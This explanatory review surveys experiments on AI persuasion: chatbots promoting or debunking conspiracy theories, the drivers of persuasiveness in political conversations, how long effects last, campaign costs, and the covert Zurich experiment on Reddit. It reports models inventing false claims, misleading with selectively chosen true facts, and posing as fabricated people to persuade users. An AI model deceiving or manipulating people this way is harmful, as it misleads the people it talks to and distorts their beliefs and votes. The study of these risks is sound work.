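In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it. In the first, promoting changed belief by an average of 1.5 points more than debunking did, with an interval from −1.0 to 4.0, so any average advantage for debunking was at most 1 point. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, as the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations.

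Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. They may have struggled to check claims while chatting, and may have preferred to hear that their suspicions were right. When GPT-4o promoted theories in these two experiments, 23 to 27 percent of its supporting claims were false.

In the first experiment, debunking changed belief by at least 40 points in 16 percent of participants, compared with 7 percent when the AI promoted the theory. True arguments may therefore be more likely to convince someone decisively, although the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results.

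In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its ability to promote theories by about two thirds and left its ability to debunk them roughly unchanged. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it still raised belief by roughly 8 points, often by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context. An instruction not to lie is therefore a useful but incomplete safeguard.

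The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Its developer evidently found a way to make the model refuse, but the researchers tested only one set of instructions, and a determined user might find others that worked.

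Claude raised belief the most of the three models, even though only about 41 percent of its supporting claims were false, compared with 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. With so few models, the pattern may be a coincidence.

The researchers corrected the false claims before participants left. In the first experiment, a second chatbot, given the whole conversation, rebutted them one by one, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The damage is therefore reversible under ideal conditions, but outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot is unlikely to receive an immediate correction from another one with access to the conversation.

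People favored the truth more in what they were willing to say publicly than in what they privately believed. Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth experiment wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would probably post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Grok or Gemini promoted the theory, the share who would post in favor rose by only 4 to 9 points, and no increase was statistically significant. People may worry about looking foolish if they share a theory that turns out to be false. If real posts follow the same pattern, a conspiracy theory that AI promotes might gain believers faster than it gains people willing to spread it.

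## What makes AI persuasive in these experiments?

The leading explanation is that AI gives people more relevant information than a human persuader can, and gives it faster. Two experiments support this directly. In one, a chatbot told to persuade without evidence no longer reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In the other, AI lost its lead over champion debaters when it was held to the length and speed of human replies. However, the amount of information doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4 did well against ordinary people in debates where it wrote very little.

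### Taking away the evidence

In the 2025 version of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4 on 1,297 people. They told some participants that the AI was trying to change their minds and asked others to debate it. In other versions, GPT-4 kept its answers concise, or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The conversation still worked with each of these changes, and failed only when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

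An attentive conversation with a machine is therefore not enough to change these beliefs. The evidence that the other versions all worked equally well is weaker, because each had only about 160 participants if the groups were the same size. If changes in belief had a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison between two versions would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so concise answers could have reduced the effect by a few points without the researchers detecting it.

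Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational focus on evidence. But people often don't know why they changed their minds, so the comparison between versions is better evidence than their explanations.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in conversations about elections. Their chatbots relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques. That might only reflect how these models usually argue, so it doesn't show that other techniques would have worked less well. To find out, researchers have to give models different instructions and compare the results.

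### Training, instructions, size and personal data

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the persuasiveness of 19 models in three experiments. In conversations averaging seven turns and nine minutes, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of the models. The experiments had no human persuaders, so the results explain why some AI systems are more persuasive than others, but only indirectly why AI is more persuasive than people.

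The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to present the policy in terms of the listener's moral values, or to give facts and evidence.

The researchers also trained some models to persuade. One method trained a model to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

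The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Gain, in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
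| Personalization | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Training models to imitate persuasive conversations added 0.3 points, which was not significant. The largest reported gain in persuasiveness from training was 51 percent, but on average the reward model made the Llama models about 32 percent more persuasive and the commercial models about 6 percent.

The researchers believe the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in the later training OpenAI gave them, yet the newer version's gain exceeds the 3.2 points they would expect from 100 times more computing power. Companies keep this training secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can say which part of it made the model more persuasive.

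Larger models still tend to be more persuasive. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. The largest used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, which would add nearly 7 points. But with the reward model choosing its replies, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

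Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). The models received each participant's starting attitude and their reasons for it, and some also received nine details such as age and party. No method of personalization added more than 1 point. This estimate is more precise than those from smaller experiments on personalization, and it suggests that personalization helps very little in political conversations.

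The instruction to give facts worked best of the eight. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. These methods may work better for human persuaders, since people may not believe that a machine cares about their experiences.

### Do conversations with more claims persuade more?

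Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured information by counting fact-checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could verify as true or false. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38) across the eight sets of instructions. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the three experiments.

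However, the number of claims is only a crude measure of what makes a conversation persuasive. The reward model made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive but added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of the gain. Most of it must have come from something else, perhaps choosing more relevant claims or answering objections better.

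The study also shows that conversation can make AI more persuasive. GPT-4o's conversations changed attitudes by 2.9 points more than its 200-word messages did, and GPT-4.5's by 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but they tested an older model with far fewer participants. A seven-turn conversation can contain much more information than a 200-word message, so the benefit may come from that as well as from the chance to respond to the other person.

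### What happens when AI has to write at human speed?

In the contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead depended on how much it could write. In the second experiment, they added an AI that had to match the length and speed of the elite debaters' replies in the first experiment, about 54 words in 95 seconds. The models didn't follow word limits closely, so the researchers adjusted the limit each day to bring the average length close to the debaters'.

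| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Turns | Claims per conversation | Points behind unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 | About 37 | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | About 12 | 4.2 (2.8 to 5.5) |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | About 5 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The researchers randomly assigned persuadees to the two kinds of AI, so this is good evidence that length and speed together produced AI's lead over the debaters.

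The researchers made the AI's replies shorter and slower at the same time, so the test can't show which change mattered. Shorter replies contain fewer claims, and slower ones may bore people or give them time to think of objections. Persuadees rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower than the unconstrained one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower for enjoyment and for feeling understood. This suggests that the loss of information mattered most. Researchers could check by testing one AI that writes long replies slowly and another that writes short replies without delay.

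### Is it the number of claims that counts?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims with the persuasive effect in each of 13 conditions, which included different groups of people and different AI models. The number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions (R² = 0.89). When the researchers analyzed claims and words together, claims were the better predictor, so length alone doesn't account for the result.

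The 89 percent figure is less conclusive than it sounds. It draws on thousands of conversations, but the correlation has only 13 data points, and the conditions with more claims also differed in other ways. For example, the elite debaters were more experienced and better prepared than the random laypeople. Claims also explained 89 percent of the differences among human persuaders, but with only four groups of them, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

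The number of claims alone also doesn't easily explain why the constrained AI tied with the coached debaters. After coaching, the debaters made 54 percent more claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to 4 or 5. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised AI's effect by 4.2 points. If the same proportional increase always had the same effect, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points, which is well outside the interval.

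The debaters therefore seem to have made each claim more persuasive, or to have persuaded people in ways that a count of claims misses. In an analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues that included the constrained AI, people were also an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the interval runs from −0.1 to 3.0. AI probably beats experts by supplying more material rather than by using it better.

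More information may not be the best way to change behavior. The researchers note that in their earlier work on petitions and other political actions, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act.

### Why did GPT-4 do well with so few words?

GPT-4's debates against survey workers are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per turn, so it wrote less than its human opponents, but it was still more persuasive than they were when it had their personal data.

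GPT-4 was probably more persuasive than the survey workers, despite writing less. It had no significant lead without the data, as one would expect if AI needs to write more to win. But since the Salvi and colleagues correction, there is no clear difference between its results with and without the data. On a rough average of the two, the odds of agreeing with GPT-4 were about 50 percent higher than the odds of agreeing with a person, with an interval from about 10 to 100 percent.

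This is consistent with the test of the constrained AI, which was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Those debaters moved attitudes about twice as much as random laypeople did, so an AI can be more persuasive than ordinary people even when it writes no more than they do. It seems to need to write more only to beat the best human persuaders.

GPT-4 relied heavily on facts and logic, so its few sentences may also have contained a lot of information. This is a guess, because the researchers compared the style of the texts but did not report how many claims each side made.

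### Confident wording, less time to object, and long lists of arguments

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won their quiz partly by sounding certain. They estimate that its frequent use of words such as "completely" accounted for about 1.4 points (interval 0.7 to 2.7) of its lead of roughly 8 points. Its longer messages accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could have mattered more than certainty or not at all. The two effects are hard to separate because the experiment did not vary length or certainty by itself.

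Confident wording does not explain AI's lead in the contests over policy. AI used fewer words of certainty or emphasis there than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead. Such words may matter more in a quiz, where a persuader arguing for a wrong answer has few facts to offer.

AI's speed may also give people less chance to argue back. Someone who receives 294 words at once may reply to one point and leave the others unanswered. The test with the constrained AI fits this explanation, since people had a minute and a half between replies to think of objections. But attitudes that people change without much thought tend to fade sooner, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign in their follow-up that AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders. This evidence against the idea is only indirect, because nobody measured how many objections people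 thought of during the conversations.

Even if the number of claims is what matters, it could work in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. A long list is also more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In that case, AI would have little need to tailor its message because it could give everyone all the arguments, which would help explain why personalization adds so little. The existing data can't separate these possibilities, but an experiment could by keeping the number of claims the same and varying how strong or relevant they are.

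### Does it matter that the persuader is an AI?

AI might be persuasive regardless of what it writes if people trust machines more than other people, or people might discount its arguments once they know the source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, which first appeared in 2025, tested this with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote one message on each of four policies, such as paying college athletes and importing prescription drugs. Each participant read one message, which was labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabeled.

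The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points. Those with the AI label were 0.1 points more persuasive than those with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label (interval −2.9 to 0.8). Neither difference is significant. The AI label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect compared with no label, which is how human writing would normally appear.

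An AI label may make a message slightly less persuasive than a human label does. Among the large majority of participants who believed the label they saw, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.8 points compared with the human one, though the interval just included zero (−3.7 to 0.1). Among older participants, the reduction was about 3 points.

The test's design probably made the AI label less likely to reduce the messages' persuasiveness. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views, corrected the messages' factual errors and described the AI as an expert. People may react differently to a label that only mentions AI, or to learning that an AI invented a personal story.

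Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent when they learned that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use the advice.

The evidence from conversations is mixed. Of the two debunking experiments that varied whether the conversation partner was labeled as a human or an AI, one found no difference and the other found that the human label worked better. In the second, participants found the conversation more threatening to their freedom when they thought they were talking with an AI, but the label made no significant difference to how much they argued back. Ballot and colleagues had expected people to feel less pressure from a machine and therefore argue back less.

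Knowing that an AI is meant to persuade them doesn't protect people either. Participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to influence them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Suspecting that an AI is politically biased may affect persuasion more than knowing it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people had heard it might be biased. After the stronger of two warnings, participants rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Their general trust in chatbots fell by only 0.10, so the warning seems to have mainly affected how they saw this conversation.

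### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

The setups that made AI most persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the experiments with 19 models, a model with web search rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to give facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

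Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalization.

| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

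The number of inaccurate claims in a conversation would therefore rise from about one to nearly seven.

The evidence suggests that false claims were a side effect of producing so many claims rather than a cause of the extra persuasion. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one Llama model to use made-up information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive (a difference of −0.7 points). This test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

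In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, telling GPT-4o to be truthful did make it much less persuasive. Most political positions have plenty of true facts to support them, but a false conspiracy theory has few, so a persuader promoting one gains more from making things up.

People rarely seem to notice when AI gets its facts wrong. In the contests with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether persuadees thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to persuadees feeling that they had learned a lot. The question about lying may have missed some doubts, since a person can suspect a mistake without suspecting a lie. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to attitude change, so any doubts did little to protect people.

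People are harder to mislead when they already know the answer, as some quiz takers did when Claude argued for a wrong one. But few people can check 37 claims about pensions or the monarchy from memory, and the conversation moves on before they can look them up.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this can happen even when a model is told to be truthful.

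## Do the effects last, and do they hold outside paid surveys?

AI's effect on political attitudes mostly fades within months, but a small part can still be measured most of a year after a single conversation. It is much less certain that AI persuades people who aren't paid to listen, because nearly all the evidence comes from surveys of people who had agreed to take part.

### What was left after five to ten months?

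In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues sent a follow-up survey to all the persuadees from their contests between AI and lay or expert persuaders. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people responded, about two thirds of the original number. They rated the policies they had discussed again, five to ten months (median ten) after the conversation. The table shows the persuasive effects of these people's conversations, in points.

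| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

AI was still more persuasive than people, but its advantage had shrunk by nearly three quarters. The human effect was no longer detectable, though the interval includes values up to a quarter of the original effect.

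At follow-up, 14 percent of AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of people's. This is only weak evidence that AI's effect fades more slowly. If 14 percent of people's effect had also remained, it would have been about 1 point and AI's lead about 0.8 points, both within the intervals. AI may still have been ahead at follow-up only because its initial effect was larger.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but they reused the preregistered statistical model from the main experiments. People who had talked with AI were as likely to respond as people who had talked with a human, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for those who did not respond.

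The 1.9 points that remained after ten months are evidence that participants weren't only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since few people would keep that up for so long. It is less clear why the other 11 points disappeared. Participants may have forgotten the arguments or heard better ones since, and some of the original change may have been politeness.

The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the experiment with the fundraisers, participants received another £1 and could again give part of it to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The difference between them was 1.4 percentage points of the bonus (interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 points right after the conversation. A charity would still keep the money from the first round, but the conversations don't seem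 to have created regular donors.

### How quickly do the effects fade?

Most other follow-ups took place after about a month. In the study of 19 models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained at that point. Conversations with GPT-4o had initially changed attitudes by about 9 points, so 3 to 4 points were left.

Chen and colleagues, who compared Claude with a video of a teacher, surveyed participants again after five weeks. On an index of three questions about college costs for undocumented immigrants, 57 percent of Claude's effect remained and 56 percent of the video's. On the question about in-state tuition alone, Claude and the video each raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 after five weeks. This is further evidence that AI's effects fade at about the same rate as those of human persuasion.

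The effects probably fade more slowly after the first weeks, perhaps because people quickly forget most of a conversation but remember an argument that struck them. If an effect lost 60 percent of its remaining size every month, only about 1 percent would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten, but 14 percent remained in the long follow-up. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

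Persuasion seems to wear off faster for political attitudes than for belief in conspiracy theories, which fell after people talked with GPT-4 Turbo and hardly rose again over the next two months. This may be because people who learn that their main evidence for a conspiracy theory is false have little reason to believe it again, while voters keep hearing new arguments for their old position.

### Conversations about candidates

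Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on voters before three national elections. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments in 2025 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

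Lin and colleagues measured the effect by comparing people who had talked with AIs arguing for opposing sides. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States (interval 2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. In Canada, after conversations with an AI that supported the candidate, the share who intended to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points and the share for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points. In the United States, the rises were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. The researchers did not check how anyone actually voted.

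The effects were probably smaller in the United States because Americans already had firm opinions of Trump in particular. An additional experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation, as it concerned a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, which voters had presumably thought about less. Among people without a strong opinion, those who talked with an AI in favor of the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one against it. Even strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more supportive than a control group, although there were only 99 of them and the interval runs from 6.0 to 23.7. AI may therefore have the most influence in votes that get little attention.

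More than a month after the US experiment, the researchers contacted the participants again and reported that about a third of the change in candidate preference had lasted. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) treated this as a reply to critics who expected the changes to be short-lived. But the estimate is uncertain because the researchers used each person's change right after the conversation to predict their change a month later, and inconsistent answers can look like lasting persuasion under this method. Suppose a voter's settled position on the scale is 60, but she happens to answer 56 before the conversation, then 60 both right after it and a month later. The analysis counts 4 points of lasting change, even if the AI had no effect on her.

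Comparing the two groups directly a month later avoids this problem. By then the gap between them was about a quarter of its original size, less than 1 point, and was not statistically significant. People who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but there was no similar difference for Trump. The US election experiment was too small to establish that the effect lasted, but some of it probably did, since about a third remained in the much larger study of 19 models.

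### Were the chatbots better than political advertising?

The election experiments included no live human persuaders, so we can't tell from them whether a campaign volunteer would have done better in the same chat. The researchers instead compared their results with earlier studies of advertising. In the United States, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes this as roughly four times the effect of ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points, which would be about one and a half times the effect of the ads.

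The comparison is also uneven because the earlier studies involved different candidates and voters, and the conversations took about eight minutes, while an ad lasts 30 or 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* is better evidence that chatbots can outperform ads, because it tested both in the same experiments. Across two issues and seven recent models, the chatbots changed attitudes more than standard campaign ads did, though the chats were still much longer than the ads.

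### Why can attitudes and actions come apart?

A lasting change of attitude matters less if the persuader needs only one action, such as a signature. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment tested eight sets of instructions for the AI. Instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures. They raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for instructions that let the AI combine all the strategies.

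Participants' own reports fit this pattern. In the first experiment, the conversations people felt they learned most from also tended to change attitudes most, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

One reason is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition before, while signing increased mainly among those who had. One petition called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs on farms. Someone who already agreed with it could hardly agree more, but might never have got around to signing a petition. The AI could persuade that person to sign without changing their attitude, and an experiment that recorded only attitudes would show no effect.

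The effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants donated 8 pence more to the organization behind the petition, from bonuses of £0.50 to £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the AI increased the average number of clicks by 2.3. This increase was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. AI may be better at getting people to do something quick than something tedious.

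These were real actions, but the setting made them easy. The petition form opened right after the conversation, when participants were already at a screen and being paid for their time. If a chatbot persuades a voter in September, the voter has to remember in November, and most of the effect may be gone by then.

### How much would it cost to persuade a voter?

A message can persuade only the people who see it, so Chen and colleagues separate political persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because every participant receives the message. To include both steps, the researchers estimated a campaign's cost per person persuaded by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the share of people reached who change their view.

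For the human side, the researchers started with the teacher's video, which raised support for in-state tuition by about 5 percentage points in the long run. Someone watching an ad before a YouTube video pays less attention than a survey participant, so they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in real life. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 who see the ad. At $50 per 1,000 views, persuading that one person costs $100.

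To recruit people to talk with a chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms, and 55 people sent the chatbot at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for running the model. If 5 percent of these people changed their view, persuading one person would take 20 conversations and cost about $74. The researchers also tried offering $1 for a conversation, and estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

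| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, through an ad on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, through an ad on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

AI is cheaper in the table only because the researchers reduced the video's effect by 99 percent and did not reduce the chat's. If 14 percent of the video's effect survived outside the survey, which was the experts' median answer, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chats. Video is the cheapest option if slightly more than 2 percent of its effect survives.

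It is reasonable to discount the effect of the chat by less than the effect of ads, since people who answer a chatbot have chosen to do so, while many people ignore ads. But a conversation counted even if the user wrote only one message, and only 73 of the 102 people who talked with the chatbot for $1 wrote a second. Counting only those people would raise the cost from $53 to about $73. The researchers also noticed from the transcripts that people on Meta engaged less than those on Prolific, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

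Newer models would lower the estimated cost of persuasion by AI. The chatbots in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* had about one and a half times the effect of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same policy. If the larger effect faded at the same rate, the cost per person persuaded would fall by about a third. Replacing the lowest expert estimate with the median makes a bigger difference than that, so the calculation can't settle whether AI or advertising is cheaper. It is more useful for identifying the numbers a campaign would need.

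### Why reach can matter more than persuasiveness

A very persuasive chatbot can have little influence overall if few people talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, fewer than 1 percent had a conversation of at least two messages. If a million people saw such an ad, about 8,800 would have that conversation and about 440 of them would change their view. If a million people watched the video, about 500 would change their view, even with the lowest estimate of its effect. In this calculation, the chatbot is 100 times as persuasive per person who talks to it, but it persuades slightly fewer people in total.

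In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin makes the general argument that the influence of digital content depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it affects each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that reach varies far more between pieces of content than persuasiveness does. Improving a message might double its effect, but a popular video can easily have a thousand times as many viewers as an unpopular one.

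Chen and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, mainly because campaigns could not get enough people to talk with them. The paid survey site Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and chatbot conversations with them would win an estimated 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win an estimated 21,000 votes. Chen and colleagues expected the risk from chatbots to grow as more people used them.

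Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. The sender starts these conversations, so voters don't have to click on an ad, but they still have to reply. To update the calculation, researchers would need to know what share of voters reply and how long they stay in the conversation.

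### The secret experiment on Reddit

One team tested AI on people who were neither paid nor aware of the experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments. The researchers counted how many comments received a "delta", a symbol that the author of a post awards to a comment that changed their view.

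According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the draft paper reported that AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. If those figures were right, they would be important evidence that AI's advantage exists outside paid surveys and may be larger there.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and condemned it because the researchers had not asked users for consent. The AI had also invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Users may have shared painful experiences with people who did not exist. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* notes that the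 researchers said they had reviewed the comments before posting to make sure none was harmful.

The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the ethics committee would adopt a stricter review process and consult online communities before future experiments. The accounts are now suspended, and the researchers decided not to publish. The Decoder reports that the researchers had argued the findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation, while the moderators feared that publication would encourage others to run similar experiments.

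The draft's numbers deserve very little weight because it was anonymous and, without a published paper, other researchers can't check the analysis. A ratio like "three to six times" can also sound dramatic when the starting figure is low. For example, if 2 in 100 ordinary comments earned a delta, 6 to 12 in 100 AI comments would have earned one, and most of the AI's comments would still have failed.

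The human side of the comparison is doubtful too. Ordinary users may write a quick remark or join a discussion late, and nobody pays them to persuade. The AI comments had passed human review, and some relied on a made-up biography that an honest person could not have used. Users also award deltas publicly and may do so out of courtesy, and a delta doesn't show whether their view was still different a week later. The experiment makes it plausible that AI can persuade people in an ordinary online discussion, but it provides no usable estimate of how much more persuasive AI is than people.

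### Would everyday conversations have smaller or larger effects?

AI is probably less persuasive in ordinary life than in paid surveys. In the contests with lay and expert persuaders, participants spent a median of 14 minutes on each conversation, and few people would give that much time to a political message from a stranger. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters also hear competing messages and can ignore the ones they don't like. If both sides in an election use equally persuasive chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out.

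Payment doesn't fully explain participants' attention. In the study of 19 models, participants could stop after two turns and still receive their full fee, but they continued for an average of seven. People who start a political conversation with AI therefore seem willing to continue it. But these participants had already agreed to take a survey, so the result doesn't show how many people would start such a conversation without being paid.

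The surveys could also understate AI's influence, because most of them measured the effect of one conversation. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and repeated conversations could sustain a large effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month. If the person has a similar conversation every month and each one adds another 10 points, the effect will eventually vary between about 7 points just before a conversation and 17 just after it.

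That example probably overstates the result, since the arguments become familiar and the tenth conversation is unlikely to add as much as the first. In the quiz with Claude, the AI's influence fell as people caught it arguing for wrong answers. Someone would also have to make the chatbot argue for the same side every time. Most people use chatbots for other purposes and may ask about politics only occasionally. However, Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, which a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't measure.

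The evidence suggests that a campaign trying to reach strangers would have smaller effects than the surveys found, because so few people accepted the invitation to chat. The effects would be much harder to predict if an assistant that people already used every day began to favor one side. Its developer would not have to pay for their attention, and they would talk to it repeatedly.

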